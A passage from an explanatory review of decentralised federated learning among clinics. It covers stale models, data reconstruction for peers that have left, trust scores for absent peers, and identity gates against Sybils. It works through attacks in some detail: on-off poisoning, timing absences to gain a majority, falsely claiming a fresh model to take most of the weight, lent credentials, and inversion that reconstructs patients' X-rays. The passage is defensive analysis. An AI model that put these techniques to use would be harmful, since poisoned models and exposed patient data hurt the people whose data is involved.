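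A returning peer that drops its own model does worse at first, because that model fitted its own data. In tests that included absences of 17 to 60 rounds, peers using the lag discount had a higher error immediately after combining models than those using plain averaging. But after ten training steps on their own data, they reached 53.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.5 per cent for plain averaging. Local training quickly restores a model's fit to the peer's own data, but can't replace what the peer missed from the others.

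Returning peers can also train for longer to catch up. The extra training alone gained 1.7 points and took 1.7 times as much computing. Combined with the cut-off, it gained 5.1 points.

The rules help only if a peer can get fresher models from its neighbours. When whole regions went offline and returned at the same time, the gain from discounting by age fell from 3.8 points to 0.7. On a ring, where a peer has only two neighbours, discounting by lag gained 1.6 points. Clinic A would gain nothing from either rule if a power cut had also stopped B and J.

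Discounting stale models also shifts weight towards peers that are often online, which could strengthen the bias that Rizk and colleagues describe. In tests where peers' availability varied widely, the cut-off helped the least available quarter of peers by only 1.2 points. Combining the lag discount with a correction that gives more weight to rarely available neighbours helped every quarter by about three points. D would need such a correction if it were often offline.

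### When a peer never comes back

If a peer leaves for good, its neighbours could keep averaging in its last model. That model never improves, so averaging it in does more harm over time. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of temporary absence, using the last model received from each offline neighbour without discounting it cut accuracy by 15.6 points.

Stępka, Gisolfi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout in Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested whether the remaining peers could replace the missing one. They trained logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on three small datasets with three clients, and removed one client for good after the fifth of 200 rounds. The others then did one of the following:

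- They kept the lost client's last model unchanged, or deleted it.
- They created a stand-in that started from the last model and trained on random data.
- They created a stand-in with data reconstructed by gradient inversion, which searches for examples that would have produced the client's last observed update.
- They created a stand-in with data reconstructed by model inversion, which needs only the last model. A model that has finished training on some data would hardly change if it trained on that data again. The method starts with random examples and adjusts them until the model fits them well and has almost nothing left to learn from them.

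The table shows accuracy with a decentralised version of federated averaging. Keeping and deleting the old model gave the same results, so they share a column:

| Data | Old model kept or deleted | Random data | Gradient inversion | Model inversion | No dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, split by class | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Digits, split by class | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
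| Wine, split evenly | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The wine data has three classes, so in the split by class each client had one. When a client left, no other client had examples of its class, and a model that can't recognise one of three classes will get about a third of its answers wrong. Model inversion recovered nearly two thirds of the lost accuracy. With an even split, almost no accuracy was lost, and a stand-in trained on random data made the model worse.

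Reconstruction worked less well with other training methods. In DJAM, each client keeps its own model but pulls it towards its neighbours' models. On the wine data split by class, DJAM scored 0.57 when the clients deleted the lost model. Model inversion raised this to 0.64, but random data did just as well, at 0.65. With DJAM, keeping the lost model was much worse than deleting it, even when the wine data was split evenly, where accuracy was 0.53 with the lost model and 0.80 without it.

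These networks were tiny, and each dropout removed a third of the clients and up to a third of the data. A short test with a small neural network on the digits showed a similar pattern. Larger models and more varied images would make reconstruction harder, so the wine result probably overstates how much of D's X-rays ten clinics could recover.

### The privacy cost of a stand-in

Researchers developed gradient and model inversion as attacks to extract private training data. When the remaining clinics use them to replace the data of a clinic that has left, they are trying to reconstruct its patients' X-rays, which federated learning was supposed to keep on site. That clinic may not know, and may even have left because it no longer wanted the others to use its data.

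The stand-ins that help learning most may also reveal the most about the missing peers' data. Model inversion on the digits produced blurred but recognisable shapes with federated averaging, but images that looked like noise with DJAM, where reconstruction helped less. Stępka and colleagues suggest that even poor reconstructions keep useful statistical patterns, so a stand-in may not need realistic images. Such patterns can also be sensitive, and Stępka and colleagues leave the privacy implications to future work.

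In *Muffliato* (Cyffers, Even and colleagues, 2022), each peer limits what its messages reveal by adding random noise to its own value before the network starts averaging. Peers see only their neighbours' messages, and each exchange mixes in other peers' values and noise, so a peer reveals less to those further away. Its direct neighbours learn the most, and on the ring they are also the ones with the models needed for a reconstruction.

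The extra protection from distance is small in a small network. Cyffers and colleagues show that the average amount a peer learns about the others is n/T times smaller than if it could see everything they sent, where n is the number of peers and T is the number of exchanges it has taken part in. A clinic on the ring has two exchanges per round, so with ten clinics this advantage disappears after five rounds. The noise each clinic added at the start still protects it, but enough noise to hide D's patients would probably also make a stand-in for D useless.

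The remaining clinics also have to decide when a silent clinic has left for good. If they wait too long, the model may lose what it learned from D. If they reconstruct D's data after a few days and D then returns, they have exposed its patients' data unnecessarily, and the network counts those patients twice until it removes the reconstructed data.

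## Can a trust score tell an absent peer from a bad one?

The clinics' trust system needs a rule for what to record each time a member misses a round, long before the others give up on it. A single score can't show whether the absent clinic has lost power, is saving computing time or is waiting for a good moment to attack, so any rule will punish some honest peers or help some dishonest ones.

### Three ways to score a missed round

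Suppose a peer in OpenCLAW-Nexus has a long, good record. Its count of good rounds, α, is 19 and its count of bad ones, β, is 1, so its score is 0.95. Both counts normally shrink by 5 per cent a round. When the peer misses a round, a system of this kind could do one of three things:

- Count the miss as a bad round.
- Freeze both counts until the peer returns.
- Let both counts go on shrinking and add nothing, so that old evidence fades.

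Jia and colleagues also calculate an uncertainty, 1 / (α + β), which rises as the evidence shrinks. Peers with an uncertainty above 0.1 can't take part in sensitive operations. The table shows the same peer after 14 missed rounds:

| Treatment of misses | Score | Uncertainty | Bad rounds needed to push the score below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as bad | 0.46 | 0.05 | None, it is already below |
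| Frozen | 0.95 | 0.05 | 13 |
| Faded | 0.95 | 0.10 (just over the limit) | 8 |

If missed rounds count as bad rounds, 13 of them lower the peer's score below 0.5, the score of a newcomer. An honest peer then has the same reason as a cheat to return under a new name. The uncertainty stays at 0.05, so the system treats the low score as being as reliable as the earlier high one, although nobody has seen the peer do anything for 13 rounds.

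Freezing an absent peer's score is easier on honest peers, but it also lets a party earn a good record and hold it for as long as it likes before using it. Jia and colleagues point out that a self-interested peer might take part only in tasks that raise its reputation. With frozen scores, it can skip all the others without lowering its score.

Fading reflects both the peer's past good behaviour and the age of that evidence. After 14 missed rounds, the peer's uncertainty passes the 0.1 limit, and one more round of training brings it back under. After 50 missed rounds, a single bad round would cut its score from 0.95 to 0.56. But fading helps only if the system uses the uncertainty. OpenCLAW-Nexus weights votes and updates by the score alone, so a faded 0.95 would count as much as a fresh one.

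Jøsang and Ismail's original formula avoids this problem because it adds one to each count after the old evidence has faded. With 18 good transactions and no bad ones, the score starts at 0.95, drops to 0.70 after 50 missed rounds and keeps drifting towards 0.5. Bad scores drift upwards in the same way. A peer with a bad record can therefore raise its score by staying away, though it could get to 0.5 faster by changing its name.

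### What RepuNet does when a model fails to arrive

RepuNet comes close to counting a missing model as bad behaviour. If a neighbour's model doesn't arrive, the scoring module halves two of that neighbour's four metrics, parameter change and arrival latency. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues intend the latency metric to detect "lack of participation" as well as deliberate delays.

Suppose all four metrics stand at 0.9, which is also their past average, and the two that the module doesn't halve stay there. With equal weights, the round score falls to 0.675 after one miss and 0.563 after two, which is below the usual cut-off of 0.6. RepuNet's shifting weights make the fall much steeper, because nearly all the weight goes to the two halved metrics. Averaging with past scores slows the fall again. The last column of the table starts from a reputation of 0.9 and counts the old reputation and the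 new score equally:

| Misses in a row | Round score, equal weights | Round score, shifting weights | Reputation, shifting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.450 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.225 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.506 | 0.113 | 0.281 |

If a clinic loses its connection for two rounds, its reputation drops below the cut-off. If it returns in the fourth round with all its metrics back at 0.9, its reputation is 0.59 and its neighbours discard its model once more. In the fifth round, its reputation reaches 0.75 and they accept its model again. RepuNet also smooths some of the metrics, which would lengthen the recovery.

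But a returning clinic's metrics may not return to normal immediately. If it sends its old model, its similarity score falls. If it replaces that model with its neighbours' average, as Wang and colleagues advise, its parameters change abruptly, and the module may treat the change as an anomaly.

### Who loses when absence lowers a score

A low attendance score adds to the disadvantage absent peers already have. In the earlier example, a parameter settled at 0.53 instead of 1.0 when D, the children's clinic, was online only half the time. If the system also weights updates by reputation and counts misses as bad rounds, D's score hovers around 0.5 while the others score close to 1. This halves D's influence again, and the parameter settles at about 0.27. If the system discards updates from peers that score below 0.6, D has almost no influence.

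Wang and colleagues note that availability depends on device quality, the owner's charging habits and the network connection. Penalties for absence therefore fall mainly on people with old phones or poor networks. In *FLARE*, Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) similarly criticise systems with fixed thresholds, which can permanently exclude honest clients because of brief network trouble or unusual data. A small rural clinic, for example, might have both brief network trouble and unusual data.

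Some designs deliberately lower scores for absence. In Shrestha's proposed framework, a peer's trust score decays exponentially while it is inactive, so that it can't keep a high score indefinitely. Irregular participation also lowers one of the four metrics that make up the score. Shrestha doesn't fix the decay rate. At 5 per cent a round, a peer with a score of 0.9 would drop below 0.40 after 17 missed rounds, and the coordinator would then admit it to at most every second round. After 26 missed rounds, it would drop below 0.25 and be suspended for two rounds. Because the score decays towards zero rather than a neutral value, an honest clinic that was closed for a month could end up with the same score as a proven cheat.

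### Keeping reliability apart from honesty

A system can avoid some of this confusion by recording how dependably a peer turns up separately from how well it behaves. Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, took an early step towards this with subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, distrust and uncertainty that add up to one. They assess a device's conduct separately from an unstable connection. For instance, a clinic that delivers only half its models, all of them good, might get a belief of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while one that delivers every model but poisons half might get a belief of 0.5 and a distrust of 0.5. A plain success rate would be 50 per cent for both.

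Kang and colleagues separate only connection problems from bad behaviour. They recognise that a low battery or fast movement can make an honest device send poor updates, but they record a negative interaction for any unreliable update, as they do for poisoning.

*Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* goes further with DMTT, a protocol for mobile devices that train without a server. Each device keeps three kinds of record about its peers:

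- Link reliability shows how often messages get through, based on signed greetings and acknowledgements.
- Source trust shows whether the peer's reports about who is connected to whom have proved correct. It is a Beta score with its own uncertainty.
- Model compatibility shows how well the peer's model copes with the device's own data.

A phone that moves out of range loses link reliability but keeps its source trust. Likewise, low compatibility would make D's model less useful to A without marking D as dishonest. A device combines these records to choose which peers to learn from, so it still chooses a poorly connected peer less often. But when the connection improves, the peer still has its earlier source trust.

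In tests with 100 mobile clients learning to recognise physical activities, between 10 and 80 per cent sent noisy models and lied about their connections. Honest clients kept an accuracy above 86 per cent on one dataset and 82 per cent on the other, and the attackers' models received no weight. These attackers were easy to expose because they claimed links only to one another. In every round, a client that had just received a message from an attacker could see that its own name was missing from the attacker's list of links. An attacker that reported its links truthfully, or lied only occasionally, would leave much less evidence.

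FLARE, which relies on a server, also measures attendance separately, but then merges it into a single score. Its temporal score is

0.7 × participation rate + 0.3 / (1 + variance in response time)

A client that takes part in 18 per cent of rounds, with perfectly steady response times, scores 0.43 on FLARE's measure of participation and timing. FLARE's two other measures look at the direction of a client's updates and how far they lie from everyone else's. If the client gets full marks on both, and all three measures count equally, its total is 0.81. A client with perfect attendance gets the same total if it scores 0.43 for suspiciously distant updates and full marks on the other measures.

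The weights also change from round to round. When FLARE detects that clients are alternating between good and bad behaviour, it doubles the factor used to set the temporal score's weight. Honest clients that participate intermittently could then lose influence because of other clients' attacks. In Younesi and colleagues' tests, the temporal score also contributed the least of the three measures. Removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 2.75 points, compared with 4.16 and 5.57 for the other two.

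FLARE also changes the scores of clients that miss rounds, perhaps unintentionally. After each round, the published algorithm adds 0.05 to the score of every client above an exclusion limit and subtracts 0.15 from the score of every client below it, whether or not the client trained. An absent client's score therefore rises if it was above the limit and falls if it was below, until the client trains again and FLARE recalculates the score.

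### OpenCLAW-Nexus when peers come and go

Jia and colleagues tested OpenCLAW-Nexus with peers leaving and arriving at random, at a rate of 10 per cent a minute. Returning peers kept their scores if they had been away for no more than 100 cycles, which fits either freezing or fading. The table shows the share of training rounds that succeeded:

| Selection of peers | Stable network | 10% of peers changing per minute |
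|---|---|---|
| By the formula that includes reputation | 91.9% | Over 89% |
| At random | 71.8% | 64.2% |

Under turnover, the reputation-based system lost less than three percentage points, while random selection lost more than seven. Selecting peers by hardware alone gave more than half of the advantage in the stable network, but the turnover test did not include that version, so reputation probably explains only part of the difference here too.

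The turnover was milder than it sounds, because a training round took only 18 to 32 seconds and about 3 to 5 per cent of peers would leave in that time. If a cycle is one training round, the 100-cycle limit is 31 to 53 minutes. Phones in the FLASH record were away for 7.6 hours on average under the strict rule, so many would return too late to keep their scores. If they then started again at 0.5, good peers would lose almost half their score, while unreliable peers would raise theirs without changing their names.

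Absent peers can also hold up votes on new models. If the 67 per cent threshold is measured against the reputation of all peers, including those offline, no model can pass once a little over a third of that reputation is absent, even if everyone present approves. This didn't happen in the test, where more than 92 per cent of votes still succeeded, although the slowest votes took about 35 per cent longer. Jia and colleagues proved that the network can't accept two conflicting models in the same vote as long as the voters and their weights stay fixed. They didn't prove liveness, the guarantee that votes keep reaching a decision while peers come and go.

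### Peers that misbehave only some of the time

Rules that forgive an honest peer's absence can also forgive an attacker that pauses. In an on-off attack, a peer behaves well long enough to restore its score, misbehaves, and then behaves well again. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues tested this with 30 per cent of the peers poisoning their models:

| When attackers sent poisoned models | F1 with RepuNet, round 8 | F1 without, round 11 |
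|---|---|---|
| Every round | 0.680 | 0.361 |
| Every second round | 0.680 | 0.683 |
| Every third round | 0.688 | 0.683 |

RepuNet didn't help against the intermittent attacks, probably because they did almost no damage. Unprotected models under intermittent attack did as well as protected models under constant attack, perhaps because honest training between attacks repaired them. The test therefore can't show whether RepuNet would stop an on-off attack that does lasting harm, such as a backdoor.

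The reputation scores are more worrying, because peers that delayed their models every second to fourth round, or flooded the network every second round, regained part of their reputation between attacks. Marroqui Penalva and colleagues acknowledge that such peers can recover influence too quickly, and suggest basing penalties on a longer history. But RepuNet's history doesn't separate attacks from missed rounds, so an honest clinic would also take longer to recover its reputation after a power cut.

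Many systems make reputation slower to gain than to lose, which limits on-off attacks but doesn't stop them. Suppose a system used FLARE's step sizes as its only rule, adding 0.05 after a good round and subtracting 0.15 after a bad one, and caught every bad round. A peer could misbehave in a quarter of rounds and keep its score level. The on-off attacker in Younesi and colleagues' tests misbehaved 30 per cent of the time, so its score would fall by an average of 0.01 a round. At 20 per cent, its score would rise by 0.01 a round. If the same system counted absence as misbehaviour, an honest peer would have to attend more than 75 per cent of rounds to raise its score, and at least 75 per cent to keep it from falling.

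FLARE identified malicious clients on the digits dataset better than seven other methods, including RepuNet. Its F1 scores were roughly 15 to 30 per cent higher than the strongest alternatives' scores, and the lead mattered most against on-off attackers. However, FLARE's server can compare ten updates in every round, which a clinic on the ring can't do.

Studies of decentralised systems have looked at simpler changes of behaviour. In an experiment in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021), one peer turned malicious at training round 100. Its reputation began to fall quickly but didn't settle at the level of other bad peers until about round 260. A peer that changed from bad to good in the same round recovered slowly. Newcomers start with zero reputation in this system, so a bad peer has little to gain from a new name. Wang and Zhao (2025) came closer to a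 true on-off attack in *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow*, where some malicious peers in simulations temporarily regained reputation by faking rounds with high contributions.

### Choosing when to be absent

An attacker doesn't have to send good updates between attacks. It can simply stay away until few honest peers are online. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, analysed this for training with a server. If f of N clients are bad, and bad and honest clients are online for fractions p_B and p_H of the time, the bad clients' expected share of those taking part is roughly

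f · p_B / (f · p_B + (N − f) · p_H)

Suppose 10 of 100 clients are bad and always online, while the other 90 are phones that are available 18 per cent of the time. The bad clients then make up 38 per cent of participants instead of 10 per cent. If they wait for a round with fewer than ten honest phones, they have a majority, and the median and similar rules no longer protect the model.

A small group of participants can include too many bad clients by chance. If a random four of the 100 clients take part in a round, the chance that at least two of them are bad is about 5 per cent. Over 100 independent rounds, this will almost certainly happen at least once. Maric and Abbas stress that such a round breaks a robust rule's guarantee but doesn't necessarily ruin the model.

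They recommend postponing any round with too few participants and limiting the weight of clients whose attendance is far from the honest norm. The limit could also affect honest clients, because a hospital computer that is always on stands out in a network of phones as much as an attacker does. Without a server, a peer may not know how many others are online, so it can't tell when a round is too small. If scores are frozen during absences, an attacker can wait without losing trust, but counting missed rounds as bad ones lowers the score of every absent peer, including honest ones.

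### Lying about freshness

The rules that help returning peers catch up create another opening. Wang and colleagues' discount relies on each peer to report how stale its own model is. Suppose a clinic combines five models, including its own. Four are honestly marked as three rounds old, and a dishonest peer claims that the fifth is fresh. With γ = 0.5, the fifth model's weight is

1 / (1 + 4 × 0.5³) = 0.67

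It receives 67 per cent of the weight instead of 20. The sharp cut-off that worked best in Wang and colleagues' tests would give it all the weight.

A false claim can also spread through honest peers. When the peers track lag, the clinic's own lag in this example becomes 1 instead of 3, and the clinic honestly reports that number. A neighbour that also has four models lagging by three rounds then gives the clinic's model half the weight. If we ignore further training, the dishonest peer's model makes up a third of the neighbour's average after two steps, compared with 4 per cent under plain averaging.

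These figures follow from the published formulas, and no experiment has tested them. Wang and colleagues write that the staleness number needs protection against manipulation and leave the method to future work. The liar gains nothing when the honest models are fully fresh, because it then gets only an equal share. It gains most after widespread outages, when returning peers most need the discount.

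DMTT checks that signed reports about connections are recent, which stops a peer from replaying another peer's old report, but a peer can still sign a false statement about its own model. A neighbour can doubt a clinic that claims to have missed no rounds after being silent for ten, but the clinic may have been training with others while that one link was down. Limiting the weight of any single model would reduce the damage from a false statement, but it would also slow the recovery of an honest peer that has only one fresh neighbour to learn from.

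## Does controlling who may join solve the problem?

Fake identities defeat trust scores mainly because anyone can create a new identity with no effort. An identity gate limits the supply by admitting only identities with an accepted credential, payment or endorsement. Somebody has to run the gate, and a good one makes a second identity hard to get without keeping out honest peers.

### What a second identity costs

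| Gate | Cost of an extra identity | Whom it shuts out | Who becomes the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional credential | Deceiving or corrupting the issuer | Peers without a licence or papers | The issuer |
| Deposit | Lost interest, and the deposit itself if the network confiscates it | Peers with little money | Whoever sets the amount and rules on confiscation |
| Computing puzzle | Processor time | Weak devices | Whoever sets the difficulty |
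| Invitation | One member's goodwill | Peers who know no members | Existing members |
| Proof of personhood | Another person's cooperation | People who can't or won't take the test | Whoever runs the test |

Puzzles are the cheapest of these to get past. If an hour of processor time costs €0.05, the 300 identities that Jia and colleagues tested against a five-second puzzle would cost about two cents in total. A network can repeat the puzzle every round, but honest clinics then also have to use computing power they need for training. Some ledgers use training itself as the puzzle, according to the survey *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025). Peers then have to verify that the training took place, which is also difficult.

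A peer gets its deposit back when it leaves, so the main cost is lost interest. Suppose each name requires a deposit of €1,000 and money earns 4 per cent a year. Three extra names cost G €10 a month in lost interest. In the earlier example, they brought G an extra €208 from a single €1,000 reward. The threat of confiscation doesn't deter G if all four names train honestly, because the network finds no bad work to punish. A network can weight votes by the amount deposited, so that splitting a deposit among several names gains nothing, but then the richest clinic has the most votes. *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* adds that a peer's financial stake doesn't correlate with the quality of its model or the value of its data.

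Invitations work only if the network limits them. If every member may invite two others, one dishonest member can bring in two fake identities, which invite four more, and so on, for a total of 62 after five generations. The network could hold members responsible for the peers they invite, but members would then probably invite fewer strangers.

Proof of personhood is meant to give each person exactly one identity. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020) contrasts this with puzzles and deposits, which amount to "one-CPU-one-vote" and "one-dollar-one-vote". In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a credential that lets people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. Somebody still has to make sure that nobody gets two credentials, and a later study, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), describes using iris scans for this. *Democratic Value and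 Money for Decentralized Digital Society* (2020) discusses "pseudonym parties", local events that people attend in person to receive an anonymous token. If all the events take place at the same time, nobody can collect two tokens, but anyone who can't attend that day gets none.

Personhood credentials suit a network of phones better than the ten clinics, because a hospital with 200 staff could bring 200 credentials while a village practice might have three. Institutional credentials suit the clinics better, since public authorities already license clinics.

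### How a credential gate works

Tertulino and colleagues built such a gate for hospitals, to protect the mortality model described earlier from fake identities. It works in five steps:

1. A hospital shows its licence and accreditation to an issuer, such as a licensing board, a health ministry or the consortium's governing body.
2. The issuer checks the papers and signs a credential containing the hospital's ledger address, the time of issue and an expiry date.
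3. Anyone can then submit the credential to the registry, a smart contract on a ledger. The contract checks the signature and dates and marks the address as authorised.
4. In each round, the hospital trains the current model and sends the registry a hash of its update. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the update. The contract records it only if the sender holds a valid credential.
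5. The hospital sends the update itself to an aggregator, outside the ledger. The aggregator discards any update that doesn't match a hash recorded for its sender in that round.

The hash commits the hospital to one particular update and keeps the model's parameters off the ledger. The issuer can revoke a credential at any time. Old credentials remain visible on the ledger, so the contract also checks the time of issue to stop an expelled hospital from resubmitting an old one.

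Tertulino and colleagues prove that no identity without a valid credential can contribute to the model, under four assumptions:

- The issuer is honest and nobody has stolen its signing key.
- Nobody can forge signatures or find two updates with the same hash.
- The ledger keeps its records intact and eventually accepts every valid transaction.
- The aggregator is honest and combines exactly the updates that the registry admitted.

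The first assumption matters most. G can no longer create a clinic by generating a key pair, but the Sybil problem returns if the issuer approves ten fictitious hospitals.

### What the gate stopped and what it let through

In the training experiments, the issuer checked credentials itself and entered the approved addresses in the registry. Sybils tried 385 times to authorise themselves and sent 15,785 hashes. The registry rejected every attempt. The model's AUC was 0.873 with the attack and 0.874 without it, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

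This result follows from the system's design, because the aggregator never uses an update from an unapproved address, no matter how many Sybils there are or what they send. The experiment shows that the software enforces the rule, but it doesn't test whether a real licensing board would spot a fictitious hospital.

The gate also can't stop a real hospital from poisoning the model. Tertulino and colleagues had the largest one or two of the ten hospitals train on swapped outcomes, as some of the Sybils did in the earlier tests. They ran each test three times:

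| Hospitals swapping outcomes | AUC with plain averaging | The three runs | AUC with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.746 | 0.886, 0.874, 0.480 | 0.894 |
| Two | 0.411 | 0.810, 0.219, 0.204 | 0.893 |

Plain averaging weights hospitals by size, which gave these two the most influence. With both swapping outcomes, the model did worse than random guessing in two of the three runs. The median gives every hospital the same weight, so these two were only a minority of the ten.

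The gate and the median therefore compensate for each other's weaknesses. The median fails when half the participants are Sybils, but with the gate in place, the AUC was still 0.893 when 15 Sybils tried to join the ten hospitals. An attacker would need to control about five real hospitals or corrupt the issuer. The evidence on insiders is limited, though, because these hospitals reported their true sizes and didn't try to plant a backdoor or evade the median. The median also has the drawback described earlier for clinics with unusual data, such as D, the children's clinic.

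### What it costs, and whether it needs a ledger

Sending a hash took about 50 milliseconds on a local test ledger, or 1 per cent of the five seconds each hospital spent training. Public ledgers are slower and charge fees. The table gives the fees for ten hospitals, assuming a price of $3,000 for one ether, Ethereum's currency. A rollup makes transactions cheaper by processing them separately and posting compressed records to the main ledger.

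| Ledger | Fee per round | Fee for 100 rounds | Typical confirmation time on a test network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum's main network | $28 | $2,812 | 10.6 seconds |
| Arbitrum, a rollup | $0.14 | $14 | 1.2 seconds |

Transaction prices vary so much that these figures are only a guide. Tertulino and colleagues assumed 20 gwei per unit of computation on the main network (a gwei is a billionth of Ethereum's currency unit) and 0.1 gwei on the rollup. At 1 gwei, a round on the main network would cost about $1.41. New pricing rules already in force on an Ethereum test network would raise the $28 to about $37. On the main network, confirmation would take about twice as long as training, so hospitals would have to start each round before the previous one was confirmed.

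The ledger isn't needed to keep Sybils out. Tertulino and colleagues point out that the same issuer could sign ordinary digital certificates, which an aggregator could check in milliseconds with almost no overhead. But hospitals would then have to trust the aggregator's operator to apply the rule and keep honest logs. With a registry, every computer that runs the ledger applies the rule, and any member can see which updates it admitted. If the hospitals already trust one operator, certificates are simpler and cheaper.

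The registry could also work without an aggregator, although Tertulino and colleagues did not test this. On the ring, A and C could each check B's credential and compare B's model with the hash on the ledger. If the registry accepted only one hash per member per round, B could no longer send A and C different models. SybilWall has to assume that no peer does this.

### Is the issuer a new central authority?

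*Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* criticises the use of a central authority to manage membership, because it is a potential single point of failure and contradicts the principles of decentralisation. Werthenbach and Pouwelse object on more practical grounds that admission systems often involve extra effort or require an invitation, which can slow adoption. This matters more for software that trains in the background on people's devices, because few people will complete an application to join something they barely notice.

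Defenders reply that admitting members is a much smaller power than running the training. *BlocksecRT-DETR* (Tahera, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which vehicles and roadside cameras learn to recognise road users. A certificate authority hands out cryptographic keys at the start and then withdraws, while a committee of roadside units combines the updates and agrees on the model. After withdrawing, the authority cannot alter the model or choose who takes part in each round, both of which a server's operator could do.

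The defence is strongest if the authority withdraws, but few networks could manage without it for long, because new clinics will want to join and somebody has to cancel stolen keys. An issuer that stays to do this, as in Tertulino and colleagues' system, can exclude a member at any time, and exclusion can change the model. If the issuer revoked D's credential, the model would lose its only source of data on children.

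The clinics can limit this power by forming a consortium, in which several existing members have to approve each newcomer. *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* describes one, MELLODDY, in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained models together on more than 2.6 billion experimental data points and improved predictions by 4 to 20 per cent over what each achieved alone. If six of the ten clinics had to approve every admission, G couldn't invent members on its own, but clinics could still agree to keep out a competitor.

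A network can also reserve the strictest checks for the most powerful roles. In AgriFLChain, a system the same survey describes, anyone may contribute data, peers need a good reputation to become aggregators, and critical decisions require several signatures.

How much controlling admission centralises a network depends on whether a suitable authority already exists. Clinics already need a licence to operate, so a licensing board that signs their credentials gains little new power over them. It gains more if it can exclude a licensed clinic from training for other reasons. Volunteers training a model on home computers have no such authority, so controlling who joins would require creating one.

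### Verified members can still free-ride or disappear

A credential shows who G is but not whether G has trained. The registry records the hash of a copied or outdated update as readily as that of an honest one. Still, a gate makes several of the earlier remedies against free-riding more effective:

- An expelled free-rider can't simply return under a new name, so the threat of losing future rounds carries more weight.
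- Newcomers no longer need to start with a low score, because G can't use a fresh identity to escape a bad record.
- If each member gets one payment, G can't collect four by splitting its data among four names.

Hashes could also stop G from copying an update from the same round if every clinic had to record its hash before any clinic sent its model, because G wouldn't have seen another clinic's update when it recorded its hash. It could still reuse an update from the previous round.

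Lasting identities also make mistakes more harmful. If a detector wrongly flags D and the others expel it, D can't rejoin under another name. A network that strictly controls who may join therefore needs more accurate detection, or a way for clinics to appeal.

Controlling who may join helps somewhat against attackers that wait until few honest peers are online. With a list of ten members and a public record of hashes, A can see that only four clinics took part in a round and leave that round's updates out of its model. But A still can't tell why the other six are missing. A returning clinic keeps its identity and record, but its model is as stale as it would be without membership control. If its credential expired while it was away, it can't contribute.

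A system that controls who may join can itself cause absences. In Tertulino and colleagues' experiments, the ledger failed to record three of the 31,500 hashes from authorised hospitals, and each time the hospital affected missed that round. They attributed the failures to temporary errors on the test machine.

Other systems certify participation itself. In *FedPoP* (2025), clients jointly sign the finished model, even if some have dropped out. A client can later prove to another service that it took part, without revealing its identity. But this doesn't prove that the client did any training, since a client that sent a copied update also took part.

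### One identity each, without names

Peers may want to keep their participation secret. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi (2023), in *AnoFel*, give the example of a model trained on data about a rare disease, where taking part suggests that a person has the disease. Anonymous credentials let members prove that they belong without revealing who they are. But a member nobody can recognise could send ten updates and pass as ten members.

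In AnoFel, a trusted source such as a hospital certifies each client's dataset by signing it. The client then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that an approved source signed its data, without revealing which one. With every update, it proves that it is a registered client. Clients can join late or skip rounds without disrupting anyone else, because their set-up doesn't depend on who else is present.

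Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi assume that clients may cheat during registration but follow the protocol during training. The assumption about training matters because each update carries a new key and nothing links two updates from the same client, so a client that cheated during training could send several updates in one round.

Newer systems close this gap with a pseudonym that stays the same within a round and changes between rounds. Mishra, Abidin and Preneel (2026), in *VeilFL*, build it from a secret number u in the member's credential and a public number gₜ that is different in every round t:

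pseudonym = gₜᵘ

The calculation takes place in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work backwards from the pseudonym to u. A toy version keeps only the remainder after division by 23:

| Clinic | Secret u | Round 1, with g = 2 | Round 2, with g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| G | 5 | 9 | 13 |

If G sends two updates in round 1, both carry the pseudonym 9, and the system discards both. In round 2, G appears as 13, and with realistically large numbers nobody could link the two pseudonyms. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the secret comes from a valid credential, so G can't make up a second secret.

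Tahera and colleagues enforce the same limit with group signatures that the roadside units can link only within a round. Signing an update takes about 28 milliseconds and checking it about 36. The researchers estimated the added delay for up to 25 clients but did not test the system against attacks. They acknowledge that a member can still send one poisoned update per round.

Mishra and colleagues also show how to identify repeat offenders. Each client splits its update into two parts that reveal nothing on their own and sends one to each of two aggregators. Together, the aggregators can check that the update isn't too large without seeing it. An oversized update or a duplicate counts as a fault. One committee can link faults by the same member without learning its name, and a second committee can help identify the member only after a set number of faults. Creating a submission took 2.1 milliseconds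 and checking it took 3.0 milliseconds, not counting the size check or any training.

The guarantee is one identity per registered account. Mishra and colleagues assume that the issuer follows the rules, and they do not address fake registrations or shared credentials. If H has no interest in training, it could lend its credential to G, which would then have two identities that nobody could link.

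Anonymity also prevents A from building up a trust score for a clinic, because A can't tell whether two good updates came from the same one. Mishra and colleagues' system links only faults, namely duplicate submissions from the same member and updates that are too large. A copied update is neither, so a free-rider that submits one would leave no record. Nobody can see who missed a round either, so honest clinics with poor connections and free-riders that send nothing both escape penalties.

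These anonymous systems all collect updates at a single committee or pair of aggregators, where duplicates are easy to find. On the ring, G could use one credential to connect to A under one name and to F under another. A and F would receive the same pseudonym but wouldn't know it unless they compared what they had received. The clinics could pass pseudonyms along, as they pass on model histories in SybilWall. But A and F are five links apart, so they would have to wait several exchanges to check for a match before they could safely use either update.

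## What has happened in training networks that anyone can join?

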